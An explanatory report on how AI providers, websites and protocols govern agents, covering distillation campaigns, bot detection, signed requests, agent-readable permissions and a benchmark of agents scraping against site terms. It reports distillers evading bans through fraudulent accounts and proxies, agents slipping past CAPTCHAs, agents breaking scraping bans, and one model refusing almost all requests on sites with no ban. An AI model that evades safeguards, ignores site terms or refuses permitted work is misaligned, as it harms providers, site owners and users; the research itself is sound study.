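To use a provider's model, a developer opens an account, gives payment details and receives an API key. The developer's software sends the key with every request, so the provider can log each request and attribute it to a customer. Classifiers, programs that sort text or behaviour into categories, then search the traffic for signs of misuse. Google combines automated detection with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. Separate safeguards can block an output before the customer receives it. OpenAI also withdraws access and lets customers appeal.

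None of these steps requires a court, proof of loss or even certainty that the customer broke a rule, so a provider can act within hours. A provider can also shut off a model for all customers, for reasons other than a customer's breach. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic responded by disabling access to them worldwide, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Any agent that ran on those models had to switch to another or stop.

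Detection is the weaker part of this system. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that the leading companies monitor for misuse "with mixed success" and have to balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to access (Toner, 2026). A strict classifier also blocks innocent customers, who may switch to a competitor.

The provider also sees only part of a transaction. In the camera sale, the buyer's model provider can read the seller's messages, because the buyer's agent passes them to the model as input. It cannot read the seller's instructions to her own agent, or tell whether that agent halved the price because it was tricked or because the seller wanted to get rid of the camera. It may not know how the buyer's agent identified itself to the marketplace either, since the developer's browser software, not the model, usually writes the user-agent string. The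 seller's provider can read the seller's instructions and the buyer's messages, but not the buyer's instructions. Neither provider has a contractual duty to the other side's user to share this information with the other provider.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as they stood in November 2025. They found that the terms made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules and that users could lose their accounts if they failed, yet the terms gave them no information about how the model works and no control over it. Newer terms for agents extend the problem from text to actions. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems, and OpenAI expects users to supervise their agents in proportion to the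 task. An ordinary shopper has to rely on the agent's developer, who can test it repeatedly before release.

Whether a provider enforces its terms depends as much on its incentives as on its powers. If an agent ignores eBay's terms, suspending its developer would mostly benefit eBay, while the provider would lose the money the developer pays for every page the model reads. Lawsuits, regulators and concern for their reputations give providers reasons to act anyway, but those reasons are strongest when the harm is serious and public. Providers don't need such pressure to act against breaches that hurt them directly.

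### Subscriptions and outside agent software

Anthropic's rule on subscriptions protects its business in this way. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. A user could connect it to Claude with an API key, which Anthropic bills by the amount of text processed, or try to use a Claude subscription, which has a fixed monthly price. An agent that works all night can process far more text than a person chatting, so a subscriber who runs one could cost Anthropic more than they pay.

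Anthropic's current policy prohibits providing access to Claude "through unauthorized means", such as services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them. A company that sold an OpenClaw service running on its customers' Claude subscriptions would clearly be at risk. A hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on her own subscription could argue that she provides no service to anyone, but Anthropic decides what it has authorised and can close her account before the dispute is resolved. The wording does not stop her from running the same agent with an API key. The rule therefore limits how people pay to run outside agent software, but not how that software behaves towards the sites it visits.

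A security argument supports part of the rule. If software disguises itself as Anthropic's own app, Anthropic cannot tell which product is producing strange traffic, much as Amazon says it cannot recognise Comet. But a provider can meet that concern with an approved connection instead of a ban. For example, OpenAI's Sign in with ChatGPT lets people connect their accounts, including some account features, to other companies' tools. OpenAI also now requires intermediaries to get its approval before they give third parties direct access to its models. This requirement does not cover ordinary applications that only use a model to power their features.

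### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Providers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but their terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Distillation is the best-documented way AI companies are said to have broken each other's terms, although it involves one company's software sending questions to another company's model rather than two agents bargaining.

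In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter, it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld, who reported the letter for Reuters.

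If Anthropic's figures are right, one campaign in spring 2026 was nearly twice as large as the three earlier ones combined, even though Anthropic had by then announced stronger defences. If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account made about 26 a day. A busy programmer might make more, so a limit on each account would not have caught the campaign. Key Investment Group allegedly got round ticket limits in the same way, by spreading its purchases across many accounts.

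Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. One account may have good reasons to ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but when hundreds of accounts send variations of that request tens of thousands of times, someone is probably collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

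Anthropic detected the laboratories' distillation but did not shut them out permanently. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. An investigation by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, described by ASIS International, also found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American companies tightened their controls.

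Small-scale distillation is even harder to detect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper from that set, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A provider that watches for massive, repetitive traffic could easily miss a project of that size.

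OpenAI's November policy is written to close gaps in the rule. It covers people who prepare training tasks, grade answers or filter data for a competing model, even if they never train the model themselves. It also covers people who do this work for another party, and outputs first produced for an ordinary purpose and later supplied as training material. These provisions are much more detailed than anything in the policy about how an agent should treat a shop or another agent.

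### The American advisory and the Chinese response

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of systematic distillation since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Some traffic passed through aggregators that removed identifying data, and operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

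None of the six companies answered requests for comment about the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making false accusations", according to Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne.

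Their general point about distillation is sound, and the US government accepts it. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, praised "legitimate AI distillation" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026), while the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. The general point does not address the more specific charge of using false accounts to get a service that the provider had refused to sell.

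People also disagree about how much of the six companies' progress comes from distillation. The advisory describes it as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, cited research papers as evidence that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. He thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. The providers have an interest in the larger estimate, because it makes their rivals' progress look copied and strengthens the case for government help. If Anthropic has the facts right, though, the breach of contract does not depend on how much the answers improved the rivals' models.

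The agencies advised providers to improve detection and share intelligence. They also suggested that providers secretly make subtle changes to the outputs they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without any way of knowing. A suspended customer at least knows something has happened and can appeal. If the customer is a developer whose agent acts on the degraded answers, those answers could also harm outsiders, for instance by leading the agent to order the wrong part from a supplier.

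### Whether a contract claim could work

Providers have relied on technical measures and on the government. In February, Anthropic listed its responses as detection, information-sharing, tighter access controls and countermeasures in its products, and did not mention a lawsuit. In June it asked for federal help, although existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

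A provider suing for breach of contract would first have to connect the laboratory to the contract. If a reseller opened the accounts under false names, the reseller accepted the terms, and the laboratory can say it did not. Anthropic's evidence against DeepSeek may be stronger than most, because Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. OpenAI's ban on acting through someone else helps against a customer that hires a contractor, but it cannot bind a company that never agreed to the terms.

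The provider would then face the argument that defeated part of X's case against Bright Data. Judge Alsup refused to let X use its terms to control the copying of posts that its users owned. OpenAI's consumer terms similarly assign to the user any rights OpenAI has in an output. A distiller could argue that OpenAI is using a contract to claim control over copying that it has given away, or that it never had under copyright. OpenAI could reply that a customer's promise not to build a competitor is an ordinary business restriction, unlike a platform's claim over millions of other people's posts. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

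Claims about access look safer. A court let X pursue its allegations about how Bright Data got into its systems, and a provider could similarly complain of false registrations and evaded bans without claiming to own its model's answers. But a judgment against a company with few assets in the United States may be hard to collect. An injunction would work only if the company obeyed it or the provider could recognise the company's new accounts, which providers already struggle to do.

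### Models that run without a key

A provider can monitor and cut off use of its model only while the model runs on computers the provider controls. A developer who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines or rented ones. The provider then receives no requests to log or classify, and has no API key to cancel. It can write conduct rules into the licence, as some open-weight providers do, but it would usually learn of a breach only from a victim or the press, and would then have to go to court.

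Proprietary and open models compete for the same developers. If Anthropic suspends a company because its agent harasses sellers, the company can move the agent to an open model. The open model may perform less well, but *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese open models, so open models are good enough for commercial use. A provider that enforces strict rules about how agents treat outsiders therefore risks losing the customer without changing what the agent does.

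Distillation makes this limit more serious. Anthropic warns that models built from extracted outputs are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing such a model spreads its abilities beyond anyone's control. The warning serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but the mechanism is plausible, since a distiller chooses which answers to copy and has no need to copy refusals. Cloud companies still have some control, because large models need expensive hardware and many developers rent it. These companies can suspend a customer's account under their terms after a complaint, but unless they run the model for the customer, they may see only that a rented machine is in use, not what the agent on it said to the seller.

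## Telling whether the other party is an agent, and whose

Like a cloud company, a website may not know when it is dealing with an agent. eBay bans "LLM-driven bots" and Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, but each can enforce its rule only against agents it can recognise. The evidence ranges from a line of text that anyone can fake to a cryptographic signature that is very hard to forge but optional.

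### Names and addresses

The user-agent string is the weakest evidence. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest agent running on Chromium may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. An agent working in a user's own browser normally sends that browser's string, so a site can learn almost nothing from a string that names Chrome. A string that names an agent suggests that the visitor is automated, though the visitor could be impersonating that agent.

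The network address is harder to fake. Some AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, so a site can check a visitor's claimed name against the list. An address in a data centre, such as Muse's, also suggests automation. But companies that rent cloud machines share address ranges with other tenants, and a dedicated range is expensive. Some cloud agents route their traffic through home connections, and an agent on the user's laptop already has the user's home network address.

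Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much each layer of evidence helps to identify a website's visitors. They recorded 1,383 visits to purpose-built websites by people, conventional bots and six AI agents, then trained a program to identify the visitor. The program was right 60 per cent of the time using only network addresses, 45 per cent using only the technical details of how the visitor opens an encrypted connection, and 81 per cent using both. Most of the errors involved software running on the researchers' own computers. Cloud agents were easier to identify.

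### Devices and behaviour

A script on a web page can read the visitor's screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and dozens of other traits. These traits alone raised Fayolle and colleagues' accuracy to 93 per cent, and all the layers together reached 99 per cent. Cloud agents stand out because they run on standard machines. ChatGPT's agent, for instance, always reported 13 processor cores. Settings meant to hide automation often made agents easier to detect, because the altered traits contradicted each other. However, the human visits all came from the researchers' two laptops, so they varied far less than visits from a shop's customers would.

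An agent in the user's own browser inherits that user's screen, fonts and processor. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (*FP-Agent*, 2026) found that OpenAI's Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude extension and the open-source Browser Use had identical device traits on the same Mac. They compared about 1,000 runs from each of seven agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 using device traits and 0.999 using timing, typing, scrolling and mouse movement. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

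The behavioural differences were large. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button without crossing the page. Several agents filled a text box in one go, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. But when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task that was not in its training data, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding device traits brought it back above 0.93. Using behaviour alone, the classifier also needed about three minutes to reach full accuracy, by which time most of the agents had finished.

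Behaviour is the best of these signals for detecting an agent in the user's own browser, because software still generates the clicks. This signal is less clear when the user and the agent share a session. For example, a shopper may browse kettles herself and then ask the agent to pay, so most of the recorded behaviour is human.

Another weakness of older detectors is that they sort visitors only into humans and bots. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, ran 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of the four human-or-bot detectors they tested each classified 30 to 39 per cent of those sessions as human. When they added "agent" as a third category, these errors disappeared. The comparison makes the new detector look somewhat better than it is, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in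 forms and read pages. The detector also relied on signs produced by the software that operates the browser, not by the way the model reasons, so an update to that software could remove them.

A detector can also identify the particular agent, at least among agents it already covers. In a small controlled test, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, told six agent products apart from one another, from people and from crawlers without error. After only three requests, though, their F1 score was just over 0.6.

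A platform that wants to complain to a model provider has the harder task of finding out which model the agent runs on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from their clicks and pauses with F1 scores of up to 0.96, as long as every model ran inside the same agent software. When they trained their classifier on one agent program and tested it on another, the results were close to chance. Training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Identification at that accuracy might help a platform decide which provider to ask, but it would be poor grounds for accusing a developer of breaking a usage policy.

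Commonly used defences do worse than these laboratory classifiers. Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Six of the seven agents still completed every task, and the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two agents that run on the user's computer, OpenClaw and Claude's extension, got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs.

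### Why an accurate detector still blocks customers

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 sessions in a day and agents account for 2 per cent of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of humans. It therefore flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agent sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 human sessions. If the marketplace blocks every flagged session, about a third of the sessions it blocks belong to human customers.

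The first two rows of the table use the same detector. The third shows a better one.

| Agents' share of sessions | Humans wrongly flagged | Agent sessions blocked | Human sessions blocked | Human share of blocked sessions | Agent sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% | 1,000 |

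When agents make up 20 per cent of sessions, the same detector's flags are correct 96 per cent of the time, but the marketplace misses ten times as many agents. While agents are rare, it can keep the share of mistaken blocks similarly low only by cutting false flags to about one in 1,000 human sessions.

None of the studies shows that a detector can do that on live traffic. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no errors, but its test set contained only about 110 human sessions. With a sample that small, a perfect score is consistent with wrongly flagging up to about 2.7 per cent of human sessions. At that rate, the detector in the example would block about 26,500 human sessions, more than the 19,000 agent sessions it caught.

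These mistakes cost a shop money. According to Shopifreaks (2026), Ilya Grigorik of Shopify argues that every extra challenge or false positive risks turning a purchase into an abandoned cart. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that blanket blocking and CAPTCHAs also obstruct accessibility tools, which some people depend on. A marketplace can reduce the damage by asking a flagged visitor to confirm an order instead of blocking the session, but some agents will pass that check too.

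### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, a specification by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, avoids guesswork by letting an agent's operator sign the agent's requests. In the camera sale, the operator of the buyer's agent, which comes from developer A, could sign the requests the agent sends to marketplace C.

1. A creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address, usually on its own domain.
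2. Whenever the agent requests a page from C, A's software uses the private key to sign part of the request. It attaches the signature, the address of the public key, and a note of what the signature covers and when it expires.
3. C fetches the public key, which it can keep for later visits, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed part, if the signature was meant for another site, or if it has expired.
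4. C applies its own rule. It might let A's agent search but not place orders, or limit it to a certain number of requests a minute.

The signature works even if C has no earlier agreement with A and A has no address range of its own. It is also better evidence than a user-agent string if C later has to show that A's agent broke a rule.

The signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A developer with a bad reputation can abandon its address and publish a new key elsewhere. The simplest permitted signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the contents of an order, so someone who intercepted it could reuse it on that site until it expired. The specification recommends that signatures expire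 within 24 hours. It also lets operators sign more of the request, which a marketplace would want if it expected disputes over orders.

Signing is also awkward for an agent that runs in the user's own browser. If A put its private key inside a program that customers install, anyone who extracted the key could sign as A. A could instead sign each request on its own servers, or give each copy of the program its own key, though separate keys might let sites track individual users.

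The signature may not identify the agent's developer, either. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* notes that many agents run in remote browsers hosted by another company. DataDome, a bot-detection company, checks signatures from Amazon's agent-hosting service and says they identify the AI platform behind a request, such as OpenAI or Amazon's cloud business. If A rents its browsers from such a host and the host signs the requests, C learns who runs the machines but not who designed the agent.

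### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Payment networks have started to vouch for agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature, but merchants check it against keys for agents that Visa has approved. The signed message shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can include details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites as Cloudflare does, describes Visa's protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay and Web Bot Auth as projects with a shared goal.

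Visa's approval supplies some of what Web Bot Auth leaves out, because a company with a stake in the payment has looked at the agent first. It is most useful at a checkout and does little for a marketplace that wants to know whose agent is messaging its sellers when no payment is in progress.

### Who signs, and what a missing signature means

Several large companies had adopted Web Bot Auth by late 2026. According to the security company CHEQ, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Shopify announced in May that it signs its own bots' requests and gives authenticated bots higher rate limits. CHEQ also reports that Google began signing in June. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* reports that Google signs only part of its bot traffic, and advises sites to keep their older checks. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted the specification in September,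 but it is still a draft, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* notes.

Agents that run on users' own computers have been slower to take part. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues listed Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as not taking part. OpenAI signed for its cloud agent but not for Atlas, its browser.

A signature identifies agents whose operators want a site to recognise them. A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, because people don't sign their requests and many agents don't either. A shop that turned away every unsigned visitor would lose nearly all its customers.

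Partial adoption even makes detecting the remaining agents less efficient. If half of the 20,000 agents in the example began to sign, the detector would catch 9,500 of the other 10,000 and still flag the same 9,800 human sessions, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Operators also have reasons not to identify their agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, changing only the user-agent string. The share of sites that refused was 0.5 per cent when the string named Firefox, 5.7 per cent when it named an unknown research bot, and 18 to 28 per cent when it named AI agents and crawlers. Most of the refusals disappeared when the same software sent Chrome's string.

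Much of this blocking was probably a defence against impostors, because Chen and colleagues could not prove that their requests came from the agents they named. Anthropic's real page-fetching service, which uses published addresses, retrieved 77 per cent of the pages that had blocked their imitation of it. Sites blocked the real service on only 2 per cent, and the service itself declined to fetch most of the other pages it failed to retrieve. Large companies can already prove who they are by publishing address ranges. Signatures could let small developers do the same cheaply, if site operators are willing to admit signed agents they don't recognise.

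The test covered reading public pages, not buying things. A shop that objects to purchases by outside agents may still refuse an agent that proves its identity, as Amazon probably would with Perplexity's Comet.

### Privacy

Behavioural detection records how every visitor types and moves the mouse, including the 98 per cent in the example who are not agents. Agents that sign avoid this, but signing creates its own record, which lets a site recognise the same operator on every visit, and perhaps the same user if each user's copy has its own key. The usual solution is to sign with one key for the whole service, so that the site learns which operator the agent belongs to but not which user it is acting for, unless that user is logged in.

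In June 2026 Cloudflare announced another response, Private Access Control Tokens, which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to TechSpot, a site that has good reason to believe someone is a real person issues an anonymous token. The person's browser can then show the token to other sites as evidence that a human, or an agent acting for one, is behind the visit, without revealing who the person is. This would help a shop stop mass abuse, but it would not satisfy Amazon's rule, because the token doesn't distinguish a person from her agent or name the agent's developer.

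Identification can also put the agent's user at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile site that can identify the model behind an agent can choose attacks known to work on that model. A signature names the operator, which may narrow down the possible models. But hiding the operator's name is a weak defence, because the researchers identified models without it in their experiments.

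### Gatekeepers

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are useful but objects that the current design makes Cloudflare the "arbiter and on-ramp". Cloudflare can point to the specification, which lets anyone publish a key without asking Cloudflare and lets each site check signatures itself and set its own policy.

That answers the objection to the protocol better than the objection to Cloudflare's position. Most sites won't write their own verification software, so they will rely on the company that already filters their traffic, and perhaps on its default settings. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and Akamai served 49 per cent of the sites in their sample but accounted for 75 per cent of the refusals. Among refusals of agents fetching a page for a user, 88 per cent came from sites whose robots.txt files did not exclude those agents. A developer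 cannot tell from such a refusal whether the site's owner chose to block the agent.

Pattison and colleagues complain that current law gives security providers, as well as platforms, almost unlimited discretion to block agents. Their proposed duty of disclosure would especially help a developer that has proved its identity and is still refused, because it would at least learn whose rule it had broken.

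### When agents meet through an API or a message

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) classified 720 web visits as coming from people, scripts or AI agents with an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent, though only twelve people took part. They relied on signals from requests and browsers, but an ordinary API client reveals only the request, which has no mouse movement, scrolling or screen size. An API service doesn't need to check whether the caller is human, because it expects software, and it can usually identify whom to hold to its terms from the account behind the caller's API key.

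A service may still want to know whether a model is involved. Xu and Li note that a simple script can use an agent's valid credentials to flood a service with junk requests. They propose a puzzle in ordinary language that a model can solve but a fixed script cannot. Eight models answered 96.5 per cent of the puzzles correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens. An abuser could still have a model solve the puzzle and a script do everything else, so the test increases the computation needed to send junk requests but does not prevent them.

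In a message channel, the main evidence is the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy by sending them carefully chosen questions. The seller's agent in the camera sale could try this on the buyer's agent. It might learn which model the buyer's agent runs on, but not who developed or uses that agent. A person who pasted in replies drafted by a chatbot could also look just like an agent.

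In that setting, Web Bot Auth helps the seller's agent only indirectly. The buyer's agent signs its requests to the marketplace, which then delivers an ordinary message to the seller. Unless the marketplace labels that message, the seller's agent can't tell that the buyer's request was signed.

If the two agents call each other directly, for example through the Agent2Agent protocol, the caller can sign its calls and the receiver can check the signatures. Akamai says Web Bot Auth can work alongside that protocol and the Model Context Protocol. Because no human customer would be calling that way, the receiver can also refuse every unsigned call, which a shop's website cannot do.

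## Terms written for agents to read

A signature on a direct call identifies the caller but doesn't show whether the caller has accepted the receiver's conditions. Companies write those conditions for people and their lawyers. Some researchers and programmers would instead write them for the agent, which can read every clause each time it acts.

### What A2A and MCP leave out

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and call one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Both can check whether a caller may use a function, but Kadaboina found that neither carries the conditions of that use or a record that the caller accepted them.

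Terms also change. A website can show returning users its new terms and block access until they accept. Neither protocol has an equivalent step, so an agent could keep calling a service under terms that the service replaced months ago.

### Consent clause by clause

Kadaboina's proposal, Anumati, adds three kinds of record to either protocol. The service publishes a numbered version of its policy, divided into clauses that each permit, prohibit or require something. Before its first call, the calling agent returns a consent record that states, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. If the agent disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that clause governs. Before each call, the agent records which clause it considered, what it decided and why.

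The last kind of record is new. Kadaboina wants evidence that the agent checked the relevant clause each time it acted, whereas an ordinary click proves only that someone accepted a document. In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data service's policy, which banned combining data to profile individuals' behaviour. The agent's own check then blocked a call it attempted for that purpose but allowed a second call for statistical analysis.

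Kadaboina also tested the design with a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of steps a system could take. All nine properties tested held. Seven were safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, such as a call taking place without a consent record. Two were liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens, such as a new policy version leading to a new consent record. The checker covered at most three policy updates, two changes to the calling agent and four recorded actions per consent, so this is not a general proof.

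The properties also apply only to the records and don't ensure that the agent is honest. In the demonstration, the marketing agent stated its own purpose, and it would presumably have passed the check if it had called its profiling "statistical analysis". Kadaboina concedes that the design assumes good faith, and expects companies to use it first between agents inside one organisation. That first use would exclude agents from different developers with opposed interests, where the need is greatest.

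Even so, consent records could help in a dispute by showing that the agent had received the terms, which section 14 of UETA does not establish. A user whose agent acknowledged a prohibition and then broke it could hardly claim not to have known about it. The developer would still not be a party to the agreement unless the agent consented on the developer's behalf.

### A permissions file for websites

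For agents that use ordinary web pages, Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which a site would keep at a fixed address. It resembles robots.txt, but it covers what an agent may do on a page as well as what it may read. The marketplace in the camera sale might publish these rules:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#place-order",
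      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#message-seller",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 20, "window_seconds": 3600 } } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Put hidden instructions in messages to sellers." }
  ]
}
```

The first rule lets an agent press the order button only after a person confirms. The second limits the agent to 20 messages to sellers an hour. The guideline at the end covers conduct that the marketplace cannot tie to a particular button. A full file also gives its version, date and author, and can direct agents to an API the site prefers.

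An agent applies resource rules and guidelines differently. The program that operates its browser can check every click against the resource rules, so if the model tries to order the camera without asking, the program doesn't press the button. This check works even if the model misinterprets or ignores the rule. Guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may fail to follow them.

Marro and colleagues distinguish compliant agents, which would follow a site's rules if they could find them, from agents that would break the rules anyway. The file is for compliant agents and deliberately contains no means of enforcement. Sites could then concentrate on blocking the rest. Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply, but developers have promised little so far. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, in which only six came with an explicit statement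 that their crawlers respect robots.txt.

Marro and colleagues expect developers to support the file because sites would block compliant agents less often. At present, agents gain little by identifying themselves as automated, and a developer gains nothing by obeying the detailed rules of a shop that blocks its agent. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent software that identified itself as automated to 555 merchants' sites, and 105 of them did not give it a readable home page. Of four large merchants that they examined more closely, three refused it access to the pages showing their offers.

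### Open-source projects that address agents directly

Open-source software projects already have rules for agents. Anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and accept or reject. Agents have made these proposals very easy to produce, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, complain of a flood of plausible but worthless ones.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies for contributors in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83 per cent allow or encourage AI help with code, but 26, about 9 per cent, bar fully autonomous agents.

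A few policies address the agent directly. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, instructs any autonomous agent to stop and "UPDATE your memory or configuration to EXCLUDE llama.cpp" from its targets. The policy of DSPy, a toolkit for building AI software, asks the agent to have its user submit the contribution instead.

Maintainers can deal with a breach without going to court. The most common remedy is to close the pull request with little or no review, and the second most common is to ban the account. Vitest, a testing tool, labels submissions that look fully automated and closes them after three days unless a person responds. Ghostty, a terminal program, keeps a public list of people who submit bad work that is clearly AI-made, and other projects can use the list.

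These remedies work because a proposed change does nothing until a maintainer accepts it. A shop is in a weaker position, since an agent's order can go through before anyone looks at it. Maintainers still lose time recognising bad submissions, however. Hora and colleagues catalogued the policies but did not measure whether agents obeyed them.

### Whether agents obey a website's terms

The most direct evidence comes from *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), which asked agents running on six models to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular websites whose terms or robots.txt files forbade it. An agent counted as complying with the prohibition if it did not scrape the page. The requests ranged from a plain instruction to one that included the full terms and a warning that the agent was legally required to follow them.

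| Model | Complied after a plain request | Complied given the terms and a legal warning | Complied when told to ignore the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement came from pasting the terms into the prompt, which raised compliance above 70 per cent for the Claude, Gemini and GPT models even without a warning or an instruction to comply. Links were much less effective. When given only the addresses of the terms and robots.txt, Claude complied on 41.5 per cent of the sites. More generally, agents that looked up the rules themselves still mostly broke them. Models may give more weight to text the user supplies than to text they find themselves.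 In that case, a permissions file would work better if the developer's software loaded it into the prompt automatically.

Oddly, the last column shows that four of the models complied with the terms more often when told to ignore them than after a plain request, perhaps because the mention of terms made them more cautious. Claude also refused 98.5 per cent of the time on 269 sites that had no ban, so it was reacting to the wording of the request rather than the sites' rules.

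The test is limited because fetching one public page does almost no harm, so a model might reasonably treat the ban as unimportant. Imperial and colleagues also counted a site as forbidding scraping if its robots.txt named a single AI crawler, which is a loose criterion. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The agents complied about as often as the 180 human participants did.

### Whether agents obey their own instructions

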